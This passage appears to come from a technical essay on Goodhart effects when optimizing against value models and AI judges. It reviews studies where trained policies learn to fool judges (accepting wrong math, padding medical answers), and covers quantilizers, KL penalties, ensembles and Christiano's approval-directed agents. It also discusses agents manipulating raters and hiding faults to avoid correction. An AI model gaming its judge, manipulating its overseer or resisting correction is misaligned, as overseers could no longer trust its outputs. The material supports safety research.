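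Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get bad ones, and GPT-5's scores reflected this. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were ties. A value model for the charity could fail in the same way if it correctly scored plans for dry districts lower on average but couldn't identify the best of three plans for one district.

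The judge could distinguish better responses from worse ones more accurately than its scores suggested. Landesberg also asked it to compare two responses directly, which raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. Some of these pairs were very easy, and the gain was less reliable with four responses. In any case, best-of-4 is such mild optimization that the judge's errors led only to missed improvement.

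Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, applied much more pressure, in a setting where the correct answers are known. He trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems. The only reward was the estimate of another model, the judge, of whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct solutions, then kept it fixed. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted before training and late in training, along with the policy's real accuracy on 200 new problems.

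| Judge | Policy size | Wrong solutions accepted, before | Late in training | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |

The judges stayed fixed while the policies learned to write more of the wrong solutions that the judges accept. In one solution, a policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it.

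Better math can't fully explain the judges' rising approval, because no combination of judge and policy gained more than 4 points of accuracy on average. When Wang rewarded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the judge was the problem in that case. For the smaller policy, even rewarding correct answers produced no detectable gain.

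Some researchers expect judges to fail when the policy becomes more capable than they are. Wang's results suggest that the judge's own ability matters at least as much. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less deeply, and in the two comparisons he planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy was fooled sooner. But with only 12 combinations, he couldn't separate the two explanations statistically. The models were also very small, and the policies were never clearly more capable than their judges.

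A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may be a poor guide to how well it withstands optimization. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a judge's accuracy did not predict whether training would exploit it, although the researchers had planted the exploitable patterns in the policy beforehand. *RLSR* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Policies quickly learned to trick small judges with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but GPT-4o largely resisted.

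### Rubrics in medicine and science

The most complete comparison of the two uses comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They first tested several judges as graders, having each decide whether responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions met each criterion in a rubric. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B, which grades responses in MoReBench, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

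They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria for which all three panel members rejected the credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-4o-mini's reward rose steeply, while the panel's assessment of the same responses improved much less and then leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

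These percentages can't be compared directly with the 17% disagreement in the grading test, because they cover only new credits and that figure covers all criteria, but the trend is clear. Results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, were consistent with the panel's. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end.

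Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters and got the same pattern, with the share of rejected credits starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size, in a different setting and with one more policy size.

They also classified 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted just one. In another fifth, the response was merely on the right topic. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, even though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Training therefore seems to select for the judge's ordinary errors more than it finds new kinds. If so, people could learn what kinds of failures to expect under training by reading the mistakes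 a judge makes in ordinary grading, but they would still underestimate how common those failures will become.

Optimization against a judge can happen without reinforcement learning. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23% to 80%. The new prompt had only adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

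### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Replacing a weak judge with a strong one doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel compare the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the model it started from. Judging by the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts. Judging overall quality without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78%.

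After training, the policy's answers scored about one point higher for completeness on scales from 1 to 7, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on things it should avoid or get right. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 28% to 43% for the first kind and fell from 52% to 50% for the second.

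This resembles what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved about scores that omit some attributes. Here, the resource that the optimizer used up was the reader's patience. The finding is only a correlation, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, and they trained each configuration once. An incomplete rubric would do little harm as a checklist for comparing the charity's three plans, because the staff didn't write their plans to satisfy it.

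### The reference is also a model

Wang could check math answers against known solutions, as could Lyu and colleagues, but most of the other experiments rely on a model to judge the true value. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends this practice. The researchers grade every response with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and look for the point where the two score curves diverge. A constant bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make one curve rise while the other falls, so a divergence is evidence that something has gone wrong.

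The absence of a divergence between judges is much weaker evidence. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true value plus noise and a set of biases, such as favoring long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to be correct. If both judges have the same bias, both will give higher scores to a policy that learns to exploit it. Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out such shared errors. Their panel members agree with human experts about as well as human experts agree with each other, but the researchers measured this agreement criterion by criterion.

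Even switching to a different judge of similar strength can shrink the measured improvement. In *Autorubric* (2026), one Gemini model supplied both the training reward and the evaluation. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh responses to the same 81 prompts, the trained model's average was still 0.795, but the untrained model scored higher than it had with Gemini, at 0.772, so the apparent improvement shrank. Because the responses were new, chance may account for part of the difference.

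Gao and colleagues mention that their setup captures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on that feedback would have scored this highly. The gap between labels and what people want could be the largest one for idealized approval, which is further from quick labels than anything in these experiments.

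### A morality classifier that steers an agent

The damage in these experiments consists of wrong sums and bloated medical answers. Text adventure games come a little closer to moral harm, because a player can steal, attack and kill. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated 25 such games to record the immoral things an agent did while playing for points.

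Their agent estimates, for each available action $a$ in a situation $s$, how many points the action will eventually bring. This estimate is $Q(s,a)$. A language model that they had trained on the commonsense cases of ETHICS then gives the action an immorality score $g(a)$. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the agent subtracts a fixed penalty $\gamma$ before it chooses:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[g(a) > \tau\right]$$

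The classifier works almost like a filter here. Once an action's immorality score is below the threshold, lowering it further brings no advantage, so the agent has no reason to look for actions with especially low scores. The agents behaved less immorally and did about as well in the games.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried putting the penalty into the reward, so that the agent loses points after an immoral action and learns to avoid it. This helped less than the filter, partly because the agent has to do something wrong before it is penalized, while the filter works from the first move. The comparison favors steering over training, but it doesn't show that agents trained on the penalty had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

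The filter is also somewhat vulnerable to selection. The agent takes the highest-reward action among those that pass, so if theft earns a high reward and the classifier misses some descriptions of theft, the agent will tend to choose those thefts. How often this happens depends on whether the classifier's misses coincide with high rewards, which an error rate on ETHICS cases doesn't measure.

Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, moved the idea to a larger benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games labeled for harm, deception and the pursuit of power. They found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, which they could reduce by steering the agents with a classifier or with moral instructions in the prompt. A language model produced the labels, so here too the reference labels come from a model. The games are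 also fiction, and people wrote every available action in advance, so no agent could come up with a harmful plan that the games' writers hadn't thought of.

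## Methods that limit how hard a value model is optimized

In most of these experiments, the true value rose at first and then fell as selection increased, so the best amount of selection lies somewhere between using the value model only for advice and optimizing against it without limit. A designer can adjust the strength of selection by setting what share of options can be selected, penalizing the optimizer for moving away from the base distribution, stopping it early, or lowering the scores that look least reliable. Each method requires some knowledge of the value model's errors, most of which the designer can't observe.

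### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by score, keeps the top share $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining options at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution. With $q = 1$, it samples from the whole base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over every option the base distribution can produce. The base distribution might contain the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

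Let $h(x) \ge 0$ be the harm that an option does and the score ignores. A quantilizer makes no option more than $1/q$ times as likely as the source does, so the reasoning that bounded the chance of a trap also gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_q}[h(x)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[h(x)]$$

where $Q_q$ is the quantilizer's distribution over options. As MIRI explains, choosing from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much on average as following the source, and choosing from the top 1% costs at most 100 times as much.

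Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher average score. If a rule made some plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as the source does, it would break the limit in the case where that plan was the only harmful one. Any rule that respects the limit for every possible pattern of harm must therefore keep each plan's probability at or below $D(x)/q$. A rule gets the highest average score under these ceilings by filling them from the top-scoring plan downward, which is what a quantilizer does.

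A limit on KL divergence favors a different rule. The table compares three rules that each have a divergence of 2.3 nats. It assumes that scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and that the top-scoring 1% of plans are all traps. The last rule, an exponential tilt, is optimal under a KL penalty.

| Choice rule | Largest ratio $c$ | Average score | Chance of a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 10 | 1.75 | 10% |
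| Best-of-26 | 26 | 1.98 | 23% |
| Exponential tilt | no limit | 2.15 | 43% |

Quantilizers also avoid a problem with satisficers, agents that accept any action above some threshold. A satisficer might build a maximizer, since the maximizer's results would meet the threshold. If people almost never hand a decision to a maximizer, a quantilizer based on their actions will rarely do so either.

### Choosing the base distribution and q

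The guarantee depends on how safe the source is. If the overnight program writes a ruinous plan once in 20 tries, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could pick a ruinous plan half the time. MIRI also mentions that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The source's average outcome may then look fine because large benefits cancel large harms, but the quantilizer may multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

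Repeated choices are another problem. If the director quantilizes separately for ten districts with $q = 0.1$, a particular combination of plans can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the source. This matters a great deal if the harm comes from the combination, as when all ten plans draw on one aquifer. If each district's harm is separate, the expected total is still at most ten times the source's.

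Even with a safe source, someone has to choose $q$. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorem in a form that makes the choice explicit. Suppose that the model overrates random plans by at most $k$ on average, and never underrates a plan by more than $b$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,b}{q}$$

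In the worst case, all the overrating is in the top share $q$ of plans. Underrated plans elsewhere make this worse, because they let the average error look small while the top plans are badly overrated.

In the simplest case, the model never underrates a plan ($b = 0$) and scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The $q$ with the best guarantee then depends only on $k$.

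| Average overrating $k$ | Best $q$ | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 2.72 |

If the director believes that $k$ is 0.001 when it is really 0.01, she will set $q$ at 0.33%, and her guarantee drops to about zero, the value of a random plan. If she believes that $k$ is 0.1, her guarantee is still 1.39, so it is much safer to overestimate the harm than to underestimate it.

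However, $k$ is easy to underestimate. If one plan in a thousand is a trap that the model overrates by 10, then $k$ is 0.01, but a test on 500 random plans has a 61% chance of missing every trap.

### When quantilizing isn't the best compromise

Carey also shows that the theorem depends on which direction the model can err in. Suppose it overrates no plan by more than $a$ but may underrate plans without limit. Taking the top scorer then loses at most $a$, and copying the source loses at most $k$. A quantilizer between the two has a worse guarantee than the better of them, because every plan in its top share could be overrated by the full $a$ while underrated plans elsewhere offset this in the average. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only copying the source has a guarantee.

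Carey's experiments used three simulated tasks in which the score rewards the wrong thing. A car has to reach a finish line, but its score measures how far right it is. A one-legged robot has to hop forward, but its score measures how far it leans. In a pinball game, the designer wants a high score without a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. Carey ranked recorded human runs by score (901, 3,835 and 380 runs, respectively) and trained quantilizers to imitate the best ones.

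Reinforcement learning agents that maximized the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But only the robot quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat imitating all the human runs, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee covers only the pinball task, where quantilizing did no better than imitation. One likely reason is a shortage of data, since the top tenth of 380 runs is only 38 examples.

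### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty doesn't fix a share of options. The optimizer may choose any distribution $P$, and pays for its divergence from the base:

$$\max_P \;\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[U] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, D)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the pressure and equals $1/\beta$ for a penalty of strength $\beta$. The solution is the exponentially tilted policy,

$$P_\lambda(x) = \frac{D(x)\,e^{\lambda U(x)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_x D(x)\,e^{\lambda U(x)}$$

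Marklund and colleagues prove that $P_\lambda$ is the only maximizer of the objective. Substituting the formula for $P_\lambda$ turns the objective into $\log Z_\lambda - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\lambda)$. The first term doesn't depend on $P$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $P = P_\lambda$.

Their formula for how $P_\lambda$ changes with $\lambda$ also shows when more pressure helps. An option gains probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the current average, so

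$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_{P_\lambda}(U, V)$$

At $\lambda = 0$, this is the covariance between score and true value on the base distribution, which is the kind of thing an ordinary accuracy test measures. A model that passes such a test is therefore good enough to optimize against very gently. At higher pressure, the covariance has to hold among the options the current policy produces, which the test no longer covers.

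This suggests a stopping rule. The director could sample plans from the current policy, collect considered verdicts on them, and stop raising $\lambda$ when high scores no longer correlate with good verdicts. About 85 verdicts would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.3, but they would probably miss a disaster that occurs once in a thousand plans.

Marklund and colleagues use the same derivative to prove their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their base distribution is uniform over the best uninformed policies, meaning the best a designer could choose while knowing nothing about the environment or human preferences. The sets of policies and outcomes must be finite, and there must be some chance that these policies differ in true value. Then, for any $K > 0$, however small, there exist a score with at most $K$ bits of information about the true value and a pressure $\lambda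 > 0$ at which the tilted policy beats the uninformed baseline. This is an encouraging result for limited optimization because, under the conditions of their Theorem 1, maximizing a score with so little information would be catastrophic.

The proof builds its own score by shrinking the true value by a factor $\eta$ and adding independent normal noise. With a small enough $\eta$, the score carries as little information about the true value as desired, but their covariance on the base distribution stays positive, so optimizing the score slightly must raise the true value. A designer's score comes from a biased reward model, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its covariance with the true value is positive. The theorem also gives no value for $\lambda$ and no minimum gain. With $\eta = 0.01$, and both true value and noise normal with standard deviation 1, tilting by 2 nats raises the true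 value by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little to justify building an AI system.

Developers can also limit optimization by ending training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both early stopping and a KL penalty as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setup, a KL penalty had roughly the same effect as early stopping, with no measurable gain in true value at a given KL divergence. Early stopping needs no change to the training method, but it doesn't cap the probability of any option, and the right stopping point may differ between runs.

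### A KL limit with heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Their proof uses a policy that raises the probability of errors above some threshold $t$ to a small amount that shrinks as $t$ grows. Suppose the errors follow the heavy-tailed distribution from the earlier comparison of best-of-$n$ rules, and the policy produces errors above $t$ with probability $t^{-0.8}$. At $t = 100$, the policy's average score rises by about 3.8 with a KL divergence of 0.27 nats. At $t = 10{,}000$, the score rises by 9.5 with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the errors are independent of quality, the average true value doesn't change.

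A language model meets the conditions for this result because its choice fully determines each new piece of text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The failure doesn't require independent errors, but the reassuring result requires errors that are independent and light-tailed, and a true value with no upper limit.

Whether training would find such a policy is a separate question. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty the score and the divergence will more likely both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. Suppose a policy has three settings: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it produces an answer with a huge error, and how huge the error is. With the divergence fixed, it can make the errors larger and offset the added divergence by lowering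 the quality or by producing the errors less often. When the average score is already large, lowering the quality reduces the score much less than producing fewer errors does.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores were roughly normally distributed, except that the results for the larger model on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger model scored as highly as possible. Giving the best one a probability of 1% would raise the average score by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and the researchers measured only scores, from which they inferred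 that the errors also have light tails.

Limiting the score to a fixed range rules out this failure, but it can cause a new one if the true value has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Capping the score also does not protect against traps that score at the cap.

### Penalizing a different kind of distance

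The usual penalty compares the actions that the new policy and the base policy would choose in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares their occupancy measures, which record how often each policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there. This matters because a small change in actions, such as one unusual signature on a contract, can put a charity in a very different position for years. The paper also replaces KL divergence with $\chi^2$-divergence, as Huang and colleagues did.

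The second change matters because, as Kwa and colleagues note, KL divergence protects poorly against heavy tails even when it compares occupancy measures. According to *Correlated Proxies*, optimizing a score under the $\chi^2$ penalty provably improves the unknown true reward. In several benchmark environments designed to provoke reward hacking, penalizing occupancy measures always gave a higher true reward than penalizing actions. The $\chi^2$ version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version, and often did better. A network trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart estimated the divergence, and the policy being optimized could in principle exploit that network's errors too.

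A short calculation shows how a limit on $\chi^2$-divergence can lead to a guarantee. Rescale the score and the true value so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the base distribution, and let $r > 0$ be their correlation. Then $U = rV + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where $W$ is the part of the score that is uncorrelated with the true value. Under any choice rule, the average of $W$ is at most $\sqrt{C-1}$, where $C$ is the average ratio $P/D$ over the chosen options. Therefore

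$$\mathbb{E}_P[V] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[U] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(C-1)}}{r}$$

The quantity $C - 1$ is the $\chi^2$-divergence as usually defined. The errors can depend on the true value in any way, as long as their variance is finite.

### Choosing n in best-of-n

This inequality can also help the director decide how many plans to search. If scores are normally distributed under the base distribution, a larger $n$ raises the average score only slowly, while the possible error again grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$. The guarantee therefore peaks at a moderate $n$. The second column assumes that the true value is normally distributed too.

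| Correlation $r$ | Pairs in the wrong order | Safest $n$ | Guaranteed gain | Gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 25% | 4 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 16 | 0.97 | 1.77 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 57 | 1.57 | 2.30 |

With a correlation of 0.95, the guarantee no longer holds by about best-of-140. The true value may still be rising at that point, and would be if the errors were normally distributed. The guarantee is based on the worst pattern of errors consistent with the correlation, and she cannot know how close her own model is to that pattern.

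The rules that Huang and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues derived for $n$ also depend on quantities that a designer rarely knows. A designer who can't find the peak should aim below it. In the earlier example, the true value peaks at 4 nats, or about best-of-150, under Gao and colleagues' formula. Half that divergence, about best-of-19, still gives 91% of the peak gain. Twice the divergence, about best-of-8,100, gives 83% and requires more than 400 times as many responses as best-of-19.

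### Ensembles and pessimism

All of these methods limit the optimizer by its distance from the base distribution, and treat every score as equally trustworthy. An alternative is to make the score itself more cautious. A developer trains several reward models that differ in their random starting points or their data (an ensemble), and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If $\bar U(x)$ is the average score and $s(x)$ is the standard deviation across the models, a pessimistic score is

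$$U_{\text{pess}}(x) = \bar U(x) - \kappa\, s(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. Taking the lowest of the models' scores is a cruder version. Unlike a penalty on distance, this lets the optimizer move far from the source when the models agree that a plan is good.

In the earlier search over 500 familiar plans and 500 novel ones, the best novel plan scored 6.8 but was worth 1.4 on average, and the best familiar plan scored 3.4 and was worth 2.7. Suppose an ensemble's average score behaves this way, and its disagreement matches the typical error, which is 2 for novel plans and 0.5 for familiar ones. With $\kappa = 1$ the novel plan still wins, by 4.8 to 2.9. The familiar plan wins only if $\kappa$ is above about 2.3. So $\kappa$ is another setting the designer has to choose, and the right value again depends on errors she can't observe directly.

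A more serious difficulty is that models trained on the same data share errors. Suppose the true value and each model's error both have variance 1, so a single model's score has a correlation of 0.71 with the true value. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this to 0.91. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging five models raises it to only 0.79, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.82.

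Pessimism doesn't fix this, because the penalty for disagreement is small where the models share an error. If no plan in the training data mentioned arsenic, every member of the ensemble may score the cheap boreholes highly, and the optimizer will find a plan with a high average score and little disagreement. The earlier results on language-model judges and image classifiers suggest that shared mistakes are common. Training the members on different data, or building them from different base models, should help, but not with a consideration that the annotators overlooked.

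### What the limits cost

Every limit on optimization reduces the potential gain. A value model with a correlation of 0.95 could pick a plan worth 3.08 from a thousand if its errors were normally distributed. A director who follows the table and stops at 16 plans would get about 1.68 in that case, giving up almost half the gain to guard against errors that may not exist. A quantilizer has the same drawback, because it can't distinguish an outstanding plan from an overrated one if both are rare and score highly. If the source would produce the best plan once in a million tries, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks that plan at most once in ten thousand tries.

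Marklund and colleagues make the same criticism of limits in general, and they consider reducing risk without giving up capability an important open problem. They suggest continuing to learn what people want while the agent acts. The designer can react to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn about people's preferences from the environment. For the charity, this would mean sending the trustees some of the search's highest-scoring plans, where errors matter most, and training the value model on their verdicts.

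In the table, raising the correlation from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the guaranteed gain by about 60% and the safest $n$ from 16 to 57. At a correlation of 0.95, no amount of searching would raise the guarantee above 0.97. The safest $n$ is finite for any correlation below 1, so a better model raises the limit on $n$ but doesn't remove it.

The director can also improve the source. If the staff remove nine tenths of the traps by checking every draft for arsenic before the model scores it, a quantilizer can use a $q$ one tenth as large at the same worst-case risk. The average plan gets better too, and that gain doesn't depend on the value model.

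## Approval-directed agents

Every method in the previous section limits how far an optimizer can push a score. Christiano's approval-directed agent has no such limit, but it scores only its own next action. In the 2014 essay that proposed it, the overseer is a human called Hugh and the agent is an AI called Arthur, which takes the action that it expects Hugh would rate highest if he considered it at length:

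$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A}\; U(a)$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions open to Arthur at that moment, and $U(a)$ is the estimated rating.

A goal-directed agent would instead take the action it expects to lead to the best outcome. The difference shows when Hugh can't foresee an action's consequences. In a chess game, a goal-directed Arthur would play a winning sacrifice that Hugh considers a blunder, while an approval-directed Arthur would play the move Hugh thinks is best.

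Arthur therefore uses a value model as both an advisor and a target. It searches for the action with the highest score, which makes the score a target. But it compares only the actions available at one moment, and each score is a judgment that Hugh would make before seeing any results. Christiano considers this a more practical relative of Bostrom's indirect normativity because Hugh has to judge only the next action, not the whole future.

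Hugh should give higher ratings to actions that he expects to have better consequences, but how much higher also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it is sound. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give 1 to a safe crossing, −100 to a crossing where the bridge collapses, and 0.9 to a detour, the expected rating of driving falls to −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

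Christiano also worries that if "at length" means very long reflection, Hugh's priorities might change in surprising ways. Christiano prefers something like a few hours under normal conditions, which is closer to real life and easier to predict.

### Errors in the estimate and errors in Hugh's judgment

Christiano argues that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits how good Arthur's decisions can be, because Arthur acts only when an option looks good to both. The arrangement could still be useful, since Arthur's estimates take much less effort than Hugh's long consideration. Christiano also hopes that the limit will rise over time as AI systems help Hugh judge the actions of more capable successors.

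To see what the limit involves, let $H$ be the rating that Hugh would actually give after considering an action at length. Hugh may lack information or misunderstand the action, so $H$ can differ from the true value $V$. The error in Arthur's score then has two parts:

$$U - V = (U - H) + (H - V)$$

A more capable Arthur predicts Hugh better, which shrinks the prediction error $U - H$ but doesn't reduce Hugh's own error, $H - V$. Suppose that the two errors are equally large, independent of each other and of the true value $V$, and that the score $U$ has a correlation of 0.71 with $V$. If Arthur learned to predict Hugh perfectly, the only errors left for Arthur's search to select for would be Hugh's. The correlation would then be 0.82 and could rise no higher, as with an ensemble whose members share half of their error.

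However, the result can be worse than what the weaker party could achieve alone. If Hugh's errors are heavy-tailed, as in the earlier table, and Arthur searches a million options for the one Hugh would rate highest, Hugh ends up worse off than if he had picked the best of three himself.

Arthur's own knowledge doesn't protect Hugh either. Suppose Arthur handles purchasing for the charity and has read a survey that found arsenic under one district. If Hugh wouldn't think to ask for the survey even after long consideration, he would approve an order for boreholes there, and Arthur would place it. The case for approval-directed agents assumes a solution to the problem of giving the overseer access to what the agent knows, which researchers call informed oversight.

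Christiano also claims that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". In his example, an apathetic overseer, Hugh, rates the actions of his agent, Arthur, only superficially. Arthur would then be a careless worker, but it would not aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values, and Hugh would soon notice the problem. An agent with slightly wrong goals might hide the problem, because a correction would interfere with its goals.

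This is convincing for errors that favor no particular action. Regressional Goodhart is mild if Arthur has few options, even when the errors have heavy tails. Extremal Goodhart depends on what counts as an action. If Arthur can press one of ten buttons, Hugh has probably seen actions like all of them. If an action is any 200-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{800}$ actions, and Hugh may misjudge some of them just as the digit classifier misjudged the images of static.

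Christiano makes a broader argument for robustness in a later post about act-based agents, his term for a group that includes both approval-directed agents and agents that imitate their users. Even a vague model of people is enough to predict that Hugh wouldn't approve of an action that kills him. Many slightly wrong models of Hugh would therefore still lead Arthur to ask him what to do and not to manipulate him, and the errors could be corrected along the way.

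Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected that a model of Hugh might learn that he approves of whatever maximizes expected utility, but get utility slightly wrong. It could then predict that he would approve of something disastrous. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, which a good learner should recognize as at least uncertain. Carey, who later ran the quantilizer experiments, agreed that the model's predictions would be robust in this way for actions people typically take. But he expected an agent that optimizes over all actions, rather than sampling from human ones as a quantilizer does, to find extreme cases where the model fails.

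### Why Arthur has no reason to raise the ratings

In the comments on his essay, Christiano responds to the concern that an agent that maximizes ratings might influence the person who gives them. In his example, action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 above X. If Hugh would ordinarily rate X at 0.5, then after the agent takes X he would rate X at 0.7 and Y at 0.8.

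| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh, if Arthur hasn't taken X | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hugh, if Arthur has taken X | 0.7 | 0.8 |

An agent that learns only from the ratings it receives compares 0.7 for taking X with 0.6 for taking Y, and chooses X. Arthur instead asks which action Hugh would rate higher. Y is ahead by 0.1 in both rows, so it has the higher expected rating whatever Arthur believes about which row applies. Arthur therefore takes Y and has no reason to manipulate Hugh. This only works if Hugh also rates some actions that Arthur didn't take.

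A commenter asked about an argument so persuasive that it would give Hugh alien values and make him approve of Arthur for presenting it. This manipulation favors one action over the others. To illustrate Christiano's answer, suppose an ordinary Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0.9 and presenting the argument at 0.1, while a manipulated Hugh would rate them at 0 and 1. An agent that maximizes the rating it will receive would present the argument, because the manipulated Hugh would rate that at 1, and the ordinary Hugh would rate doing nothing at only 0.9.

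Arthur's choice depends on $p$, the probability it assigns to manipulating Hugh. The expected rating of doing nothing is $0.9(1-p)$, and the expected rating of the argument is $0.1(1-p) + p$. Arthur presents the argument if $p$ is above 44%. Manipulation can therefore be self-fulfilling, with Arthur presenting the argument because it expects to.

Christiano relies more on two other protections. Actions should be too small to contain a whole attack, and Hugh's rating should be defined as the one he would give if Arthur did not take the action. The second rule fixes $p$ at zero, so Arthur does nothing.

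### Actions that Hugh misrates

Neither protection helps when Hugh is wrong without having been manipulated. Christiano admits that Hugh may give high ratings to actions he doesn't understand, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take those actions.

His answer is to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur normally chooses which calculations to make and which options to consider based on what will help it find a highly rated action. An internally approval-directed Arthur would make a calculation only because Hugh would rate that calculation highly. Hugh would presumably disapprove of Arthur searching for Hugh's mistakes, so Arthur wouldn't do it.

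Some commenters doubted this, because each internal decision also relies on ratings that could be wrong, so the problem seems to reappear one level down. Christiano replied that the trouble comes only from a goal-directed process beneath the lowest approval-directed one, and that the bottom level should consist of simple heuristics and ordinary program instructions that don't search for anything. He conceded that his largest concern was whether sensible behavior would emerge from many small approved steps, which might be more brittle than building goal-directed behavior from goal-directed parts. Hugh might also approve of every step without understanding the decision they add up to.

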